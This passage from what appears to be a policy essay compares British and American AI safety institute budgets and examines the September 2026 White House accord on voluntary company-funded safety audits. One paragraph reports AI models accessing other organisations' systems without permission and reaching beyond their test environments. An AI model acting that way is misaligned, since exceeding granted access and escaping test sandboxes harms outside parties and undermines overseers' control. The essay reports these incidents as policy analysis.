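Budgets for the other members are harder to compare. Their attendance at meetings shows that they stayed interested, but it is weaker evidence than spending. Britain probably did not raise its budget to make up for American cuts, because the American centre's cash did not fall and Britain's planned budget drops to £60 million from 2026–27.

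The gap in dollars widened. At the same exchange rate as before, Britain's budget was 8.6 times the American centre's $10 million in 2025–26 and 7.8 times in 2026–27, close to the Associated Press's estimate.

Counting American spending more broadly narrows the gap with Britain but does not close it. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, a sum MacKenzie had described as a ceiling. NIST may spend more, but the minimum is well below the $78 million that Britain plans for its institute alone.

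The White House has asked for $28.0 million for the American centre in fiscal year 2027, which would cut the ratio to 2.8 to 1. Congress has not granted the request, and some of the money would go to promoting American AI against foreign competitors.

Allies lost more in information than in money. The American centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. Each $10 million now buys other countries less, because nobody outside the government can read the assessments and they are no longer a public good.

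### Who pays under the September 2026 accord

AI safety also had something closer to a crisis in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI reported that models had reached beyond their test environments. Kindleberger would have expected a leader to provide more help then. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

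President Trump instead turned to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
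3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies will presumably pay, since they are doing the hiring. If each of the six spent $1.7 million, the total would be slightly more than the American centre receives in a year.

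Having companies pay for safety testing could increase the total amount of it, and they can afford it far more easily than NIST can. It also makes sense for the businesses that create a risk to pay for checking it. But these payments would not make the United States a leader in Kindleberger's sense, because its government is not bearing the cost. They don't fit the coercive version well either, since Washington is asking its own companies to pay, not its allies.

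The quality of the audits is uncertain. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or limit the audit so that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter professional standards, but the accord does leave these questions open.

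For allies, these audits differ from a government test mainly in who gets the results. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers includes sending reports to any government. Other countries will benefit if an audit leads a company to fix its model, but they may never learn what the auditor found.
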